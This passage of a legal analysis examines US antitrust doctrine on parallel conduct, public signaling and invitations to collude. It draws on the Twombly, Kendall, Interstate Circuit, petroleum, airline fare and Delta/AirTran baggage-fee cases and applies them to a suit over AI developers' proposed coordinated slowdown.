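The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, has applied *Twombly* strictly. Its rulings bind the trial court in the suit against the AI developers. In *Kendall v. Visa U.S.A., Inc.* (2008), Judge Carlos Bea considered a suit by a hair salon and other businesses over the fees they paid on credit card sales. In the court's example, a customer pays $100 for dinner by card and the restaurant receives $97. The customer's bank or Visa keeps $2, and the restaurant's bank keeps $1.

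The businesses alleged that Visa, MasterCard and three large banks had conspired to set these fees. The trial judge let them question an executive from each card company under oath before they rewrote their complaint. Even then, Bea wrote, they had not answered the basic questions: "who, did what, to whom (or with whom), where, and when?" The banks had adopted fees set by an association they belonged to, and neither membership in the association nor a seat on its board was enough to show that a bank had joined a conspiracy.

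Bea also held that facts are insufficient if they "could just as easily suggest rational, legal business behavior". The merchants' banks charged more than the fee they had to pay themselves, just as restaurants charge more for an omelette than the eggs cost.

Some judges on the court have doubts about this standard. In a later suit by two former employees of LG Electronics' American subsidiary, a Ninth Circuit panel upheld a dismissal because the plaintiffs could not answer the *Kendall* questions. One judge in the majority doubted that *Kendall* applied *Twombly* properly but followed it as binding law, and a third judge dissented. The questions are hard for outsiders to answer because conspirators usually keep the time and place of their meetings secret. Anyone can see who made a public pledge, when and in what words, but the plaintiff must still show that the firms agreed.

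### Plus factors in the guitar case

Bea (2015) examined the plus factors one at a time in *In re Musical Instruments and Equipment Antitrust Litigation*. Guitar Center sold nearly a third of the musical instruments bought at retail in the United States. Between 2004 and 2009, it pressed five manufacturers, including Fender, Gibson and Yamaha, to set minimum prices at which any shop could advertise their guitars, and all five did. Buyers alleged that the manufacturers had also agreed among themselves to do this, but the court held, two to one, that the alleged facts did not suggest such an agreement.

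Action against self-interest usually carries the most weight, but Bea distinguished between mild and extreme cases. A firm that raises its price first takes a small risk, because it can reverse the increase if nobody follows, so the move is compatible with conscious parallelism. An agreement becomes more likely if the move would have been reckless without assurances from rivals. The guitar makers had taken no such risk. By the buyers' own account, each had yielded to a powerful customer that promised large orders in return.

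On this reasoning, the length of a slowdown in AI development would matter. A developer can make up for a two-week delay in a release, but if it stops training for six months while its rivals continue, it may never catch up. A long pause would therefore look riskier without some assurance from the others.

A common motive is very weak evidence of an agreement. Bea reasoned that every firm wants higher profits, so every group of competitors has a motive to collude. Souter had given as little weight to the telephone companies' shared wish to keep newcomers out.

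Communications between competitors matter more, but how much depends on what they discussed and where. The buyers pointed to the industry's trade association meetings, where Guitar Center had allegedly argued for the pricing policies. The trial judge had already ruled that remarks made to many people at open panel discussions could not reasonably be the terms of an illegal agreement. Bea added that trade associations routinely gather information about prices, and that a firm does not join a conspiracy by attending a meeting where someone advocates a strategy.

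The FTC had investigated the same association and obtained a consent order that barred it from helping members exchange price information. Bea gave the order no weight as evidence of an agreement, because the FTC had acted under Section 5, which does not require an agreement, and had not alleged one. For the same reason, an FTC order against a developer for inviting collusion would not show that another developer had accepted the invitation.

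An abrupt change suggests an agreement if several firms make it together for no other apparent reason. Even the telephone companies in *Twombly* conceded that plaintiffs could rely on complex and unprecedented price changes by several competitors "at the very same time". The guitar makers adopted their policies over about three years, which looked to Bea like separate responses to the same customer.

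Structural conditions such as a small number of sellers and high barriers to entry make both collusion and conscious parallelism easier, so they cannot show which took place. The subscribers in *Twombly* lost even though four companies had 90 percent of the market.

The guitar buyers also relied on figures for 2006, when the number of guitars sold fell by 9.62 percent while the average price rose by 6.13 percent. Judge Pregerson, who dissented, found this perhaps the most suggestive fact in the case. But the figures covered all guitars, including cheap imports that the defendants did not make, and higher costs could have produced the same pattern.

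More broadly, Pregerson complained that the majority had dismissed the factors one by one, when together they made an agreement plausible. This is a reasonable criticism of the method, since several weak clues can be stronger evidence together than separately. Here, though, Guitar Center's pressure explained most of the clues at once.

### A complaint that survived and a claim that failed

Bea contrasted the guitar case with *In re Text Messaging*, in which an appeals court in Chicago had allowed customers' claims against four wireless carriers to proceed in 2010. The main differences between the three complaints were these:

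| | Telephone companies | Guitar makers | Wireless carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Four companies with 90 percent | Five manufacturers, and imports from others | Four companies with 90 percent |
| Alleged conduct | Stayed in their own territories | Adopted similar policies over three years | Moved to a uniform price structure all at once, then raised prices by a third |
| Reason for each to act alone | A long history as regional monopolies | Pressure from a large customer | None apparent, since costs were falling |
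| Result | Dismissed | Dismissed | Allowed to proceed |

The wireless customers nevertheless lost in 2015, because what they found in discovery did not meet the stricter standard that applies at summary judgment.

That standard comes from two Supreme Court cases from the 1980s. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), brought by a herbicide distributor whose supplier had dropped it, the Court required evidence "that tends to exclude the possibility" of independent action. The Court applied this test to summary judgment in *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), in which American television makers accused Japanese rivals of conspiring to sell below cost. An inference of conspiracy must be reasonable when compared with the innocent explanations. Plaintiffs need not rule out every innocent explanation, but they lose if the evidence fits independent action equally well.

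Stevens accused the majority in *Twombly* of applying much the same test before the plaintiffs had seen any evidence. Souter denied it, and the wording differs, because facts can suggest an agreement without tending to exclude independent action. *Kendall* narrows the difference, because if a plaintiff loses whenever the facts suggest lawful conduct "just as easily", the judge is already comparing explanations at the start of the case.

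### California's new statute and the latest rulings

California lawmakers have tried to lower this pleading standard for claims under the Cartwright Act, the state's antitrust statute. AB 325, in force since January 2026, deals mainly with pricing software that competitors share, but its rule on complaints covers every conspiracy claim under the act. A plaintiff must allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible but need not allege facts "tending to exclude the possibility of independent action".

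The new rule is close to what Souter said he was requiring, so its main effect may be to stop state judges from applying the *Monsanto* test or a strict reading of *Kendall* at the first stage of a case. It may do less in federal court, where judges generally apply federal procedural rules even to state-law claims. A plaintiff with a Cartwright Act claim there may still have to satisfy *Twombly* and *Kendall*.

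The Ninth Circuit did not change the rule on parallel conduct in *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a suit by hotel guests over pricing software that several Las Vegas hotels used. The guests had dropped their claim that the hotels agreed with one another, and the court held that each hotel's separate license for the software did not restrain trade.

According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), the Justice Department has argued in cases about competitors who exchange information that firms also act in concert when they show that they have accepted an invitation to act together. Under this view, it does not matter whether a court could infer an agreement from plus factors. The Supreme Court took a similar approach in 1939 to film distributors who had all received the same letter from a theater manager.

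## Film distributors, gasoline and airline fares: signals treated as agreement

In 1934 R. J. O'Donnell, who ran two affiliated theater chains in Texas and New Mexico, asked eight film distributors to make his competitors charge more for tickets, and they largely did. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Interstate Circuit v. U.S.* (1939) that the distributors had joined an unlawful conspiracy, whether or not they had first agreed with one another. Later cases involved signals that competitors sent each other directly. Oil companies announced in the press that they were ending discounts, and airlines posted fare increases that they could withdraw before any passenger paid them.

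### One letter to eight film distributors

O'Donnell's main chain, Interstate Circuit, had 43 theaters in six Texas cities. It owned all but one of the first-run theaters there, which showed each film before any other theater in the city. The eight distributors competed with one another and supplied about 75 percent of the leading feature films shown in the United States. Each depended on Interstate, which paid more than 74 percent of the license fees they collected from theaters in those cities.

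A new film opened at Interstate's best theaters for 40 cents or more and later moved to independent theaters. Most of these charged 15 cents or less, and they often showed two films for one ticket. O'Donnell wrote that Interstate would not show a distributor's films at its top prices unless the distributor required later showings to cost at least 25 cents in the evening and barred double features. He addressed the letter to all eight distributors' local managers by name, so each could see who else had received it.

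Meetings followed, and each distributor agreed with Interstate to impose both conditions. The distributors did so in Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston and San Antonio, but not in Austin or Galveston, and all refused a similar demand for the Rio Grande Valley. Independent theaters in the four cities had to raise their prices by 25 to 150 percent or give up the most popular films.

Nobody testified that the distributors had also agreed with one another. Justice Stone, writing for the majority, inferred an agreement from the circumstances. A distributor that imposed the conditions alone risked losing the independent theaters' business, whereas all could profit if they acted together. The conditions also radically changed how the industry worked. Stone found no persuasive innocent explanation for why the distributors had accepted the demands in the same four cities and refused them elsewhere. The distributors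 had their local managers testify that there was no agreement but did not call the executives who had negotiated with Interstate, and Stone counted this against them.

He then held that the government did not need to prove such an agreement. It was enough that the distributors knew that "concerted action was contemplated and invited" and then took part in the plan. They did not have to accept at the same time or speak to each other. They also renewed the arrangement for two more seasons, by which time each knew that the others had joined.

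This holding would help a plaintiff suing the two gas stations, because the first owner used the board to invite the second into a common plan, and the second took part by raising her price.

Courts and commentators usually describe *Interstate Circuit* as a case of a letter followed by parallel compliance. *Interstate Circuit and Conspiracy Theories* (2019), an article in the University of Illinois Law Review, calls this account a myth. Paramount, one of the distributors, partly owned Interstate, so Interstate was negotiating with its own parent and the parent's rivals. Stone mentioned both the affiliation and the meetings, but the usual summaries omit them. Negotiations give competitors far more chances to exchange assurances than a letter does. The case is therefore weaker support than its reputation suggests for finding a conspiracy among firms that merely read the same public proposal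 and then acted alike.

Later courts have also asked for stronger evidence. The distributors who won *Theatre Enterprises* had all refused the same theater, but they had answered separate requests and kept to their existing practice. *Monsanto* and *Matsushita* then required evidence tending to exclude independent action. In the guitar case, a dominant retailer pressed its suppliers for a common policy, as Interstate had, but the suppliers won because each had its own reason to comply. Today, a plaintiff who relies on an invitation will usually have to show that accepting it made little sense unless others accepted too.

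Amodei's essay of September 2026 resembled O'Donnell's letter in that every rival could read it and knew that the others were reading it. But the film distributors wrote specific terms into their dealings with theaters and enforced them. A developer that posts "I agree" has not yet taken part in a slowdown. It would come much closer to what the distributors did if it later delayed a model on the terms Amodei proposed.

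### Why oil companies announced their discounts

Between 1968 and 1972, most drivers on the West Coast bought gasoline from independent station owners who could buy from only one oil company. The company charged them a standard wholesale price minus a discount. Retail prices typically fell for three to eleven weeks as discounts grew. The companies then withdrew the discounts at about the same time, and within one to four weeks prices were back near their old level. Arizona, California, Oregon and Washington sued, alleging that the companies had agreed on these increases.

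The trial judge granted the companies summary judgment. The Ninth Circuit reversed in *In re Coordinated Pretrial Proceedings in Petroleum Products Antitrust Litigation* (1990), allowing a jury to hear the claims without finding that the companies had broken the law. Judge Nelson wrote that the pattern of prices would not have been enough by itself. A company could withdraw its discounts and restore them within days if too few rivals followed, as Union Oil did in February 1971, so the increases could have come from conscious parallelism.

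The case survived largely because of the companies' press releases. Several companies told the press when they withdrew discounts, sometimes in advance. Mobil, for example, announced on March 26, 1970, that it would end its discounts on March 30. When the states' lawyers asked executives why they had announced the changes, almost all said they wanted competitors to learn of the increase quickly and hoped they would follow.

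Competitors could easily miss an unannounced price increase. Prices varied so much from station to station that a rival could not tell whether an oil company had raised its wholesale price or a few station owners had raised their own. ARCO blamed this confusion for the failure of an increase in January 1970. An internal memorandum recommended telling all the news media about the next one, as early "as Legal will approve". A company lost customers every day that it charged more than its rivals. Standard Oil of California (now Chevron) led three increases and lost an average of more than 19 percent of its sales volume within a week.

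Nelson read *Matsushita* as setting a two-part test for cases in which plaintiffs have only circumstantial evidence. If the defendants can offer another plausible explanation for their conduct, and if treating that conduct as evidence of conspiracy would significantly deter useful competition, they win summary judgment unless the plaintiffs produce less ambiguous evidence.

The oil companies met the first part, because Nelson accepted that a company might have its own reasons for publicizing an increase. They failed the second because almost nobody except their rivals needed the information. Drivers cared about the price at the pump, and station owners heard about changes directly from their supplier and could not switch to another. The announcements thus "served little purpose other than to facilitate interdependent or collusive price coordination". Nelson wrote that she would have decided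 differently about announcements of retail prices, which drivers need in order to shop around.

The companies objected that anyone could read the information. Nelson called this argument circular, since the information was public only because the companies had published it. She quoted Posner's view that the legality of an exchange should not depend on whether firms make it privately or through public announcements.

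The companies' earlier conduct also made the announcements look worse. Until the late 1960s, employees had often asked competitors about their prices directly. One Standard Oil official visited rivals in Los Angeles and was told to leave their names off his expense reports when he took them to lunch. After the Supreme Court condemned an exchange of prices among makers of cardboard boxes in *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), Mobil dropped direct contacts and began posting its wholesale prices at all its plants. A Mobil official testified that the company had not meant to "change our way of life because of a decision in a court case". Nelson concluded that a jury could regard the public announcements as a substitute for the private calls.

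A plaintiff might make a similar argument about the AI developers' private contacts before Amodei's essay. The argument would be much weaker if the developers had discussed only safety, because the oil companies' private calls were about the same prices they later published.

#### Holding back refineries

The states also accused the oil companies of agreeing to hold back supply, which is closer to a slowdown in AI development. By the early 1970s, several companies had concluded that surplus gasoline was causing price wars. When a trade group recommended eliminating the surplus, someone at Shell wrote in 1971, "good thought--how accomplish short of collusion". The companies exchanged forecasts of supply and demand, some of them chose not to expand their refineries, and a shortage followed.

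The companies answered that their refineries had been running at the highest rate they could sustain. The states did not dispute this but replied that the companies had deliberately avoided building more. Nelson held that a jury could infer that the companies had an understanding to slow the growth of capacity. A company can reverse a price increase within days, but it cannot quickly catch up if it decides not to build a refinery and its rivals build theirs. It would therefore be unlikely to hold back without some assurance from the others.

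Nelson was more cautious about supply forecasts than about wholesale discounts, because many people outside the oil industry use forecasts to plan. She would not have let a jury infer a conspiracy from an exchange of forecasts and a shortage alone. But the states could also point to evidence that the companies wanted to weaken independent sellers and recognized that the plan would work only if all of them took part.

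Amodei likewise proposed slowing the growth of capabilities rather than reducing existing services, so a plaintiff could compare a long slowdown by several developers to the unbuilt refineries. The developers could answer that the oil companies wrote about higher prices in their own memoranda, while the developers' statements are about cyberattacks and loss of control.

In *The Petroleum Products Litigation Adds to the Debate and Doubt*, the antitrust lawyer Donald Baker warned that a standard that is too strict lets probable conspiracies escape, while one that is too loose can turn a firm's harmless independent conduct into a "conspiracy". Nelson tried to limit the second kind of error by asking what useful conduct a ruling would discourage. Under that test, companies still face the expense of a trial when their announcements have no obvious audience except competitors.

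### Airline fares with a date attached

In December 1992, the Justice Department sued eight large airlines and the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP), a clearinghouse the airlines owned. The airlines sent their fares to ATP at least once every workday, and ATP passed them on to the other airlines and to the reservation systems that travel agents used. The department alleged that the airlines had used this system to negotiate, as described in *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al., Proposed Final Judgment* (1994).

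An airline could give a fare a "first ticket date", when it would go on sale, or a "last ticket date", when it would end. Neither date bound the airline. It could also attach the same footnote code, such as "A" or "32", to fares on several routes to show rivals that it wanted them to treat those fares as a package. The airlines' software sorted the fares and revealed these links. Travel agents saw one route at a time and could not see the codes.

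To raise fares, an airline would typically post higher ones with a future first ticket date. Its rivals could match the fares and the date, propose different fares or do nothing. The airlines often postponed the date for weeks while they exchanged proposals, and the increase took effect only when all the important competitors had matched it. A Continental employee wrote that an increase could be "delayed again and again until we have the full cooperation" of the other airlines.

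Announcing a fare increase in advance was attractive because an airline lost nothing if its rivals refused to follow. Suppose an airline gains $1 million from a higher fare if its rivals follow and loses $3 million in sales if they do not. If it has to charge the higher fare while it waits, the increase is profitable on average only if the chance that they will follow exceeds 75 percent, since 0.75 × $1 million equals 0.25 × $3 million. If it can post the fare for next month and withdraw it before it takes effect, it loses nothing when they refuse, so even a 10 percent chance makes the attempt worthwhile.

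#### How American answered Delta

The government described an exchange from April 1989 that concerned the end of a discount. By the government's account, it went as follows:

1. American offered a discount between Dallas and Chicago, two of its hubs, on a few flights a day.
2. Delta had many empty seats on that route and offered the discount on all of its flights.
3. American extended its own discount to all its flights, but with a last ticket date only a few days away. It also posted a version limited to two flights, to go on sale later. Delta could see from this which fares American wanted.
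4. American posted the same low fares between Dallas and Atlanta, two of Delta's hubs, with the same footnote code and the same last ticket date. The matching details linked the two routes.
5. A Delta employee noticed the match and called the Atlanta fares an "obvious retaliation". Delta withdrew its broad Chicago discount and limited it to two flights.
6. American withdrew its Atlanta fares, even before their last ticket date.

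American had in effect offered to end its discount on Delta's route if Delta limited its discount on American's. The fare, the code and the date conveyed all the terms, so American did not need to telephone Delta. The early withdrawal in the last step suggests that American had not posted the date to tell passengers how long the sale would last, because it would then have had a reason to keep to it.

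The price of a round trip between Dallas and Chicago rose by as much as $138 for many travelers. The government identified more than fifty such agreements, covering hundreds of routes. Its economic expert studied one that affected 400 routes and estimated that passengers on 29 of them had overpaid by at least $11 million. No court tested this figure at trial, and the filing gives no estimate for all the agreements together.

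The government alleged that exchanges like the one between American and Delta were price-fixing agreements and illegal per se. It separately challenged, under the rule of reason, the airlines' agreement to run the ATP system in a way that helped them coordinate, even when they did not agree on a particular fare. In the oil case, Nelson had suggested that the states could similarly challenge an agreement to exchange price information without proving that the companies had fixed prices. The AI developers could face the same kind of claim over a system for sharing their plans or monitoring each other's training, though they would have a better case for its public benefits than the airlines did.

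#### What the airlines could still say

United and USAir settled on the day the government sued. The other six airlines and ATP accepted similar terms in March 1994, subject to court approval. American still denied breaking the law. The settlement was to last ten years. It banned first ticket dates and allowed last ticket dates only in narrow circumstances, mainly for sales advertised to the public or to match another airline's sale. It also barred the airlines from using codes to link routes and from posting fares solely to tell competitors about their plans. The government added that the airlines could not use press releases to negotiate fare increases with any precision.

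An airline could still make general public statements about future fares, as long as it did not give dates, or amounts for particular routes. For example, it could announce that it expected fares to go up because its costs had risen. It could also study its rivals' public fares and lobby the government.

American's lawyer asked the Antitrust Division about an airline that raises its fares on a Friday, when few people are buying tickets, and withdraws the increase on Sunday if its rivals have not matched it. The division replied that the settlement allowed this, even as a regular pattern. Passengers could buy tickets at the higher fares, so the airline risked losing sales for at least 24 hours. The division also allowed an airline to answer a rival's discount with a discount on one of the rival's important routes, as long as passengers could buy the tickets.

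Under these terms, American could have put much the same pressure on Delta as it had in 1989, but without the dates and codes that made its offer so clear. The settlement made airlines' signals vaguer and more expensive, and therefore made coordination less reliable, but airlines could still watch and respond to each other.

### What makes a signal suspect

US antitrust law has no general ban on announcing future prices or plans. Nelson explained that an exchange of price information helps establish a Section 1 violation if it is evidence of an agreement on prices or if it results from an agreement that unreasonably restrains trade. The film, gasoline and airline cases suggest that a signal is more suspect the more conditional, revocable and specific it is, and the less useful it is to customers.

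| Signal | Conditional on rivals? | Cost if rivals refuse | Specific? | Useful to customers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil company's notice that it is ending discounts | In practice | Lost sales once the increase takes effect | Yes | Hardly |
| Airline's fare increase with a future date | In practice | None | Yes: route, amount and date | Slightly |
| Airline's weekend increase | In practice | At least a day of lost sales | Yes | Yes, they can buy at that fare |
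| Airline's remark that rising costs will push up fares | No | None | No | Somewhat |
| Anthropic's pledge of June 2026 | Yes, explicitly | None | No rate or starting date | Somewhat |

Each feature makes coordination easier. Rivals learn from the condition what they must do in return. If the firm can freely withdraw the offer, it can keep proposing terms until they accept. Details let everyone settle on the same terms and notice when someone departs from them. If customers cannot use the announcement, the firm has few innocent reasons to make it.

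The strength of a case also depends on what rivals do next. The weekend fare increase is conditional, revocable and specific, but the Antitrust Division allowed it because the fares were actually on sale. A company loses nothing by making the remark about rising costs, but a rival learns too little from it to know what to match.

Companies have good reasons to publish their plans. A traveler who knows that a fare will rise next week can book now, and a factory can budget for a more expensive raw material. The Supreme Court accepted in *Maple Flooring Manufacturers' Association v. United States* (1925) that sharing some kinds of market information can help businesses avoid waste. Investors also want to know about future prices and capacity, which complicates disputes over remarks on earnings calls. Companies would tell the public less if courts treated every forecast as an invitation to collude.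 European law has its own rules for announcements that reduce uncertainty among competitors.

The airlines' last ticket dates were a poor example of this benefit, because the Department of Justice found them wrong 54 percent of the time. In 28 percent of cases, the fare stayed on sale for at least fifteen days after its last ticket date, so a passenger who hurried to buy in time might have gained nothing. Accurate dates would have been easier to defend, but they would also have helped competitors coordinate.

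The AI developers have a larger legitimate audience than the oil companies did. Legislators deciding whether to require a slowdown need to know whether developers would accept one and on what conditions. Business customers may want to know that a new model could arrive late, and employees may care whether their company would stop in an emergency. A court applying Nelson's test should hesitate to treat a general statement about these matters as evidence of conspiracy.

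That argument would weaken if the statements became more precise. Suppose a developer announced that it would delay its next model by three months from March 1 if two named rivals did the same, and then kept moving the date until both had matched it. Legislators might learn something from the first announcement, but the changing dates would mainly help the rivals. The developer's internal messages would then matter a great deal. Similarly, the oil executives lost their best defense when they testified that they had written their press releases for competitors.

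## AirTran and Delta: a public statement that one airline would follow another

In October 2008 the chief executive of AirTran, a low-cost American airline, told investors that it was ready to charge passengers for their first checked bag but would rather wait for Delta to do so first. Delta announced a $15 fee thirteen days later, and AirTran matched it a week after that. Passengers sued both airlines, alleging that AirTran had invited Delta to raise prices and that Delta had accepted. This is the closest American case to a company promising to act if a rival did, and the rival then acting. The airlines failed to get the suit dismissed in 2010 but won on the evidence in 2017.

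### A standoff in Atlanta

AirTran and Delta both had hubs in Atlanta and together carried about 92 percent of the airport's traffic. Judge Timothy Batten (2017), in *In re Delta/AirTran Baggage Fee Antitrust Litigation*, described how each watched the other over the summer of 2008. On May 21, American Airlines had announced a $15 fee for a first checked bag, and by early October United, US Airways, Northwest and Continental charged the same. Delta's chief executive, Richard Anderson, thought a ticket should include one checked bag, and he ended the first internal debate with an email saying, "No $15.00 fee. Issue closed."

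AirTran wanted the fee, which it expected to bring in $60 million to $84 million a year, but feared losing passengers if Delta did not charge it too. Its executives looked for ways to let Delta know. Kevin Healy, AirTran's head of marketing and planning, suggested announcing a fee for a future date and withdrawing it if Delta did not follow. The airlines in the 1992 fare case had used first ticket dates in the same way. When the chief executive, Robert Fornaro, learned that Delta was watching AirTran for a move, he wrote that Delta "should hear through the grapevine" that AirTran was preparing its computers.

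Scott Fasano, an AirTran manager who had worked at Delta, tried to find out Delta's plans from former colleagues. In August he reported that one had told him over coffee that Delta was ready but wanted AirTran "to jump first". Healy reprimanded him and said such conversations "can't happen".

AirTran held its quarterly call with investors and analysts on October 23. Kevin Crissey, an analyst at UBS, asked whether the airline would introduce a first-bag fee. Fornaro answered that the programming was in place but that AirTran had chosen not to charge the fee, primarily because its "largest competitor in Atlanta" had not done so. For the moment, he said, AirTran would "prefer to be a follower". Crissey asked whether AirTran would consider the fee if its competitor had one. Fornaro replied, "We would strongly consider it, yes."

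He did not name Delta, but he clearly meant it. Delta could learn from his answer that AirTran was able to charge the fee, why it was holding back and what would lead it to start. Like Anthropic's "we expect that we would" in June 2026, his answer was weaker than a promise.

Delta's revenue managers had been estimating how much a fee would earn after some passengers switched to airlines without one. Their estimate depended partly on whether AirTran would match the fee, and they revised it twice within about a day of Fornaro's answer.

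| Delta's analysis | Chance that AirTran would match | Middle estimate for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 50 percent | Loss of $46 million |
| October 23 and early October 24 | 75 percent | Loss of $19 million to $35 million |
| Later on October 24 | 90 percent | Slight gain |

The executive who ordered the last change admitted that he had made up the number, though he thought it was more realistic. Delta's senior executives approved the fee on October 27. Delta announced it on November 5, AirTran followed on November 12, and both airlines began charging $15 on December 5.

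### Why the passengers could proceed

The passengers' complaint described a public exchange that began six months before Fornaro's answer, much of it about the number of flights. AirTran said on its April call that it would stop growing and that the industry needed to remove more capacity. Delta said the next day that it "can't do it alone" and hoped other airlines would "act responsibly". In July AirTran announced a cut of 7 to 8 percent. On October 15 Delta told investors that charging separately for services was "where we need to go as an industry". The passengers treated Fornaro's remarks eight days later as the last invitation.

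In an earlier opinion under the same title, Batten (2010) allowed the Section 1 claim to proceed. The airlines objected that they had mostly spoken about "the industry" rather than each other. Batten thought it reasonable to infer that each was addressing its closest rival, since they monitored each other's calls and attended the same conferences. The airlines also argued that companies may lawfully announce their prices. Batten replied that the passengers had alleged more than announcements, because they claimed that each airline had signaled it would cut flights and raise prices "if the other Defendant acted in concert".

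The complaint also had enough detail to meet the pleading standard that the telephone subscribers failed to meet in *Twombly*. The passengers could quote the speakers, date the statements and point to changes that followed, including Delta's reversal on the fee.

Batten conceded that Fornaro's remarks might be weaker evidence because they were a reply to an analyst. But a judge may not weigh evidence on a motion to dismiss, and a rival can learn as much from an answer as from a prepared speech. Batten likewise accepted that Delta's merger with Northwest, which already charged the fee, might turn out to be the real reason for Delta's decision, but he said the passengers were entitled to test that explanation.

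The airlines' broadest argument was that securities law, which encourages companies to tell investors about their plans, ruled out an antitrust claim based on earnings calls. Batten answered that this would give businesses "a free pass to collude in public forums". He rejected the argument again in 2017.

The judge did dismiss the passengers' claim that each airline had attempted to monopolize the market by inviting the other to collude, because neither could have gained a monopoly that way. Private plaintiffs cannot use Section 5 of the FTC Act, so the passengers had to show that Delta had accepted AirTran's invitation.

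The passengers also wanted an order barring the airlines from sharing future plans where competitors were listening. Batten warned that such an order might violate the First Amendment, because it would stop the airlines from disclosing any plans for prices or capacity. A court that wanted to stop AI developers from publishing conditional pledges would face the same problem and would have to word its order narrowly.

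The two airlines had also negotiated jointly with Atlanta's city-owned airport, and they invoked the legal protection for competitors who petition the government. Batten let the passengers cite the negotiations as evidence of motive, even if the airlines could not be liable for them. By that reasoning, a plaintiff might also cite the AI developers' joint appeals to the federal government without challenging their right to make them.

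### Seven years to the next ruling

The airlines asked for summary judgment in August 2012 but did not get a ruling until March 2017. Much of the delay came from Delta's failure to produce its documents. The Justice Department had demanded records about the fee in February 2009, but Delta let its systems keep deleting emails and overwriting backup tapes for about three months afterward. In 2011, months after discovery should have ended, Delta found a box of forgotten tapes in its computer security team's "Evidence Locker" and handed over another 60,000 pages. Another 29 unsearched tapes turned up in 2012.

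The passengers filed four motions for sanctions in four years. In a 2015 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, Batten complained that the suit had "turned into litigation about litigation". By then he had ordered Delta to pay a total of about $7.5 million, in sums of $1.3 million, $3.5 million and $2.7 million, mainly for the passengers' lawyers and a computer expert. Skift (2015), in *Delta Air Line's 'Ineptitude' Costs It Another $2.7 Million in Baggage Fee*, guessed that Delta had earned more than $2.7 million from bag fees at a single airport in a year.

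The passengers had asked for a much harsher sanction, an order barring Delta from denying the conspiracy. Bruce Brown, a lawyer Batten had appointed to examine the dispute, advised against it in *Special Master's Report and Recommendation on Plaintiffs' Motion for Discovery Sanctions* (2014). He found no proof that Delta had acted in bad faith or that crucial evidence was missing, and Batten agreed.

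AirTran had to wait just as long, though nobody sought sanctions against it. In a brief, AirTran Airways (2015) counted more than six years of litigation, tens of millions of pages and dozens of depositions. In July 2016 Batten let the passengers sue as a class, which could include about 28 million people, according to a later update to an article by Mirando (2010). If each had paid the $15 fee only once, damages would have come to $420 million before tripling, enough to make many companies settle even a doubtful claim.

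### What Delta's documents showed

To reach a jury, the passengers now needed evidence that tended to exclude independent action. They could easily show parallel conduct, since the two airlines had introduced the same fee on the same day. They also offered six plus factors, but Batten rejected all six.

Delta's most useful documents predated Fornaro's answer. A June presentation estimated that the fee could bring in $220 million a year even if 40 percent of the passengers who checked bags stopped doing so, but it advised Delta to wait until the end of the summer and look again. On September 28, almost four weeks before the AirTran call, Anderson suggested introducing the fee after the merger because it would bring in a lot of revenue. Meanwhile, other airlines were reporting that the fee worked. Northwest expected $250 million to $300 million a year from its new charges, and US Airways had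 seen no difference in bookings between airlines with the fee and those without.

By October the economy was collapsing, bookings were falling and Delta had a pension plan to fund. Delta was also about to merge with Northwest, which already charged for first bags. When Delta announced its first-bag fee, it said it was matching its charges to Northwest's, and it cut its second-bag fee from $50 to $25. The passengers called the merger a pretext for the fee, but Batten found that a company may have several reasons for one decision.

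The passengers' best evidence was Delta's analysis of the fee, which changed from projecting a loss to projecting a gain after Fornaro spoke. Delta replied that the revenue managers opposed the fee and had written the analysis to argue against it. Its top executives testified that AirTran had not influenced their decision. Batten added that an airline that estimates how a rival will respond probably has no agreement with that rival, because if it had one, it would already know the response.

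The executives' testimony is the least convincing part of this defense. They had a strong reason to deny AirTran's influence, and the presentation they saw on October 27 assumed a 90 percent chance that AirTran would match. Batten's point about uncertainty is better, but Delta could still have accepted an invitation simply by acting, as the film distributors did in *Interstate Circuit*. Delta's safest argument was that it could lawfully use what AirTran had said in public. Even if Fornaro's answer was decisive, Delta would only have been responding to public information about a competitor.

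Fasano's inquiries were private, so they might have supported the claim of an agreement, but the passengers could not connect any of his contacts with the executives who set the fee. Two of his emails went to people who had left Delta, and the two station managers he claimed to have spoken to had no part in the fee decision.

### Was the answer an invitation?

Batten doubted that Fornaro had invited Delta to do anything. Investors had a legitimate interest in bag fees in 2008, and several airlines had discussed them on their calls. The passengers suspected that someone had planted the question. Crissey swore that he had asked it out of his own interest, and transcripts showed that he had also asked American, Delta, JetBlue and US Airways about bag fees.

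AirTran was also undecided. After Delta's announcement, some AirTran executives wanted to keep bags free and win customers from Delta, and the company did not decide until November 10. Several Delta executives had thought Fornaro's remarks were improper or unwise under antitrust rules, which made it less likely that they had accepted an offer.

The economists on each side disagreed about whether the remarks could have persuaded Delta. The passengers' expert, Hal Singer, used a prisoner's dilemma to argue that neither airline would have introduced the fee without assurance from the other. AirTran's expert, Andrew Dick, answered that Delta should have ignored Fornaro's remarks as "cheap talk", meaning a statement that is easy to make and binds nobody. An airline that planned not to charge for bags might have said the same thing, because it would also have wanted Delta to start charging. AI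 developers have a similar problem, since one that intends to race would still want its rivals to slow down.

Like Bea in the guitar case, Batten read the plus factor of action against self-interest narrowly. He reasoned that a firm that refuses to raise its price unless its rivals do is merely recognizing that its profits depend on their prices. On this view, a developer would not incriminate itself just by admitting that slowing down alone would be against its interests.

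### The appeal and its limits

At the appeal hearing, the passengers' lawyer warned that the ruling would become "a template for lawful price fixing", as Courthouse News reported. In *Martin Siegel, et al. v. Delta Air Lines, Inc., et al.* (2018), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit affirmed the ruling that March in one sentence, relying on Batten's "well-reasoned decision". Compass Lexecon, whose economist had testified for Delta, reports in *Delta/AirTran Antitrust Case* (2018) that the full court refused to rehear the case that June. The Supreme Court declined to review it on January 7, 2019, which ended the litigation.

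The outcome does not bind the California court hearing the subscribers' suit against the AI developers. The Eleventh Circuit covers only Alabama, Florida and Georgia, and it did not publish its decision as precedent. The California court must follow the Ninth Circuit, including Judge Nelson's opinion about the oil companies' press releases. Batten quoted that opinion with approval and agreed that a public remark could in principle support a Section 1 claim. He reached a different result largely because Fornaro's answer was useful to investors, whereas the oil companies' announcements were useful to almost nobody except competitors.

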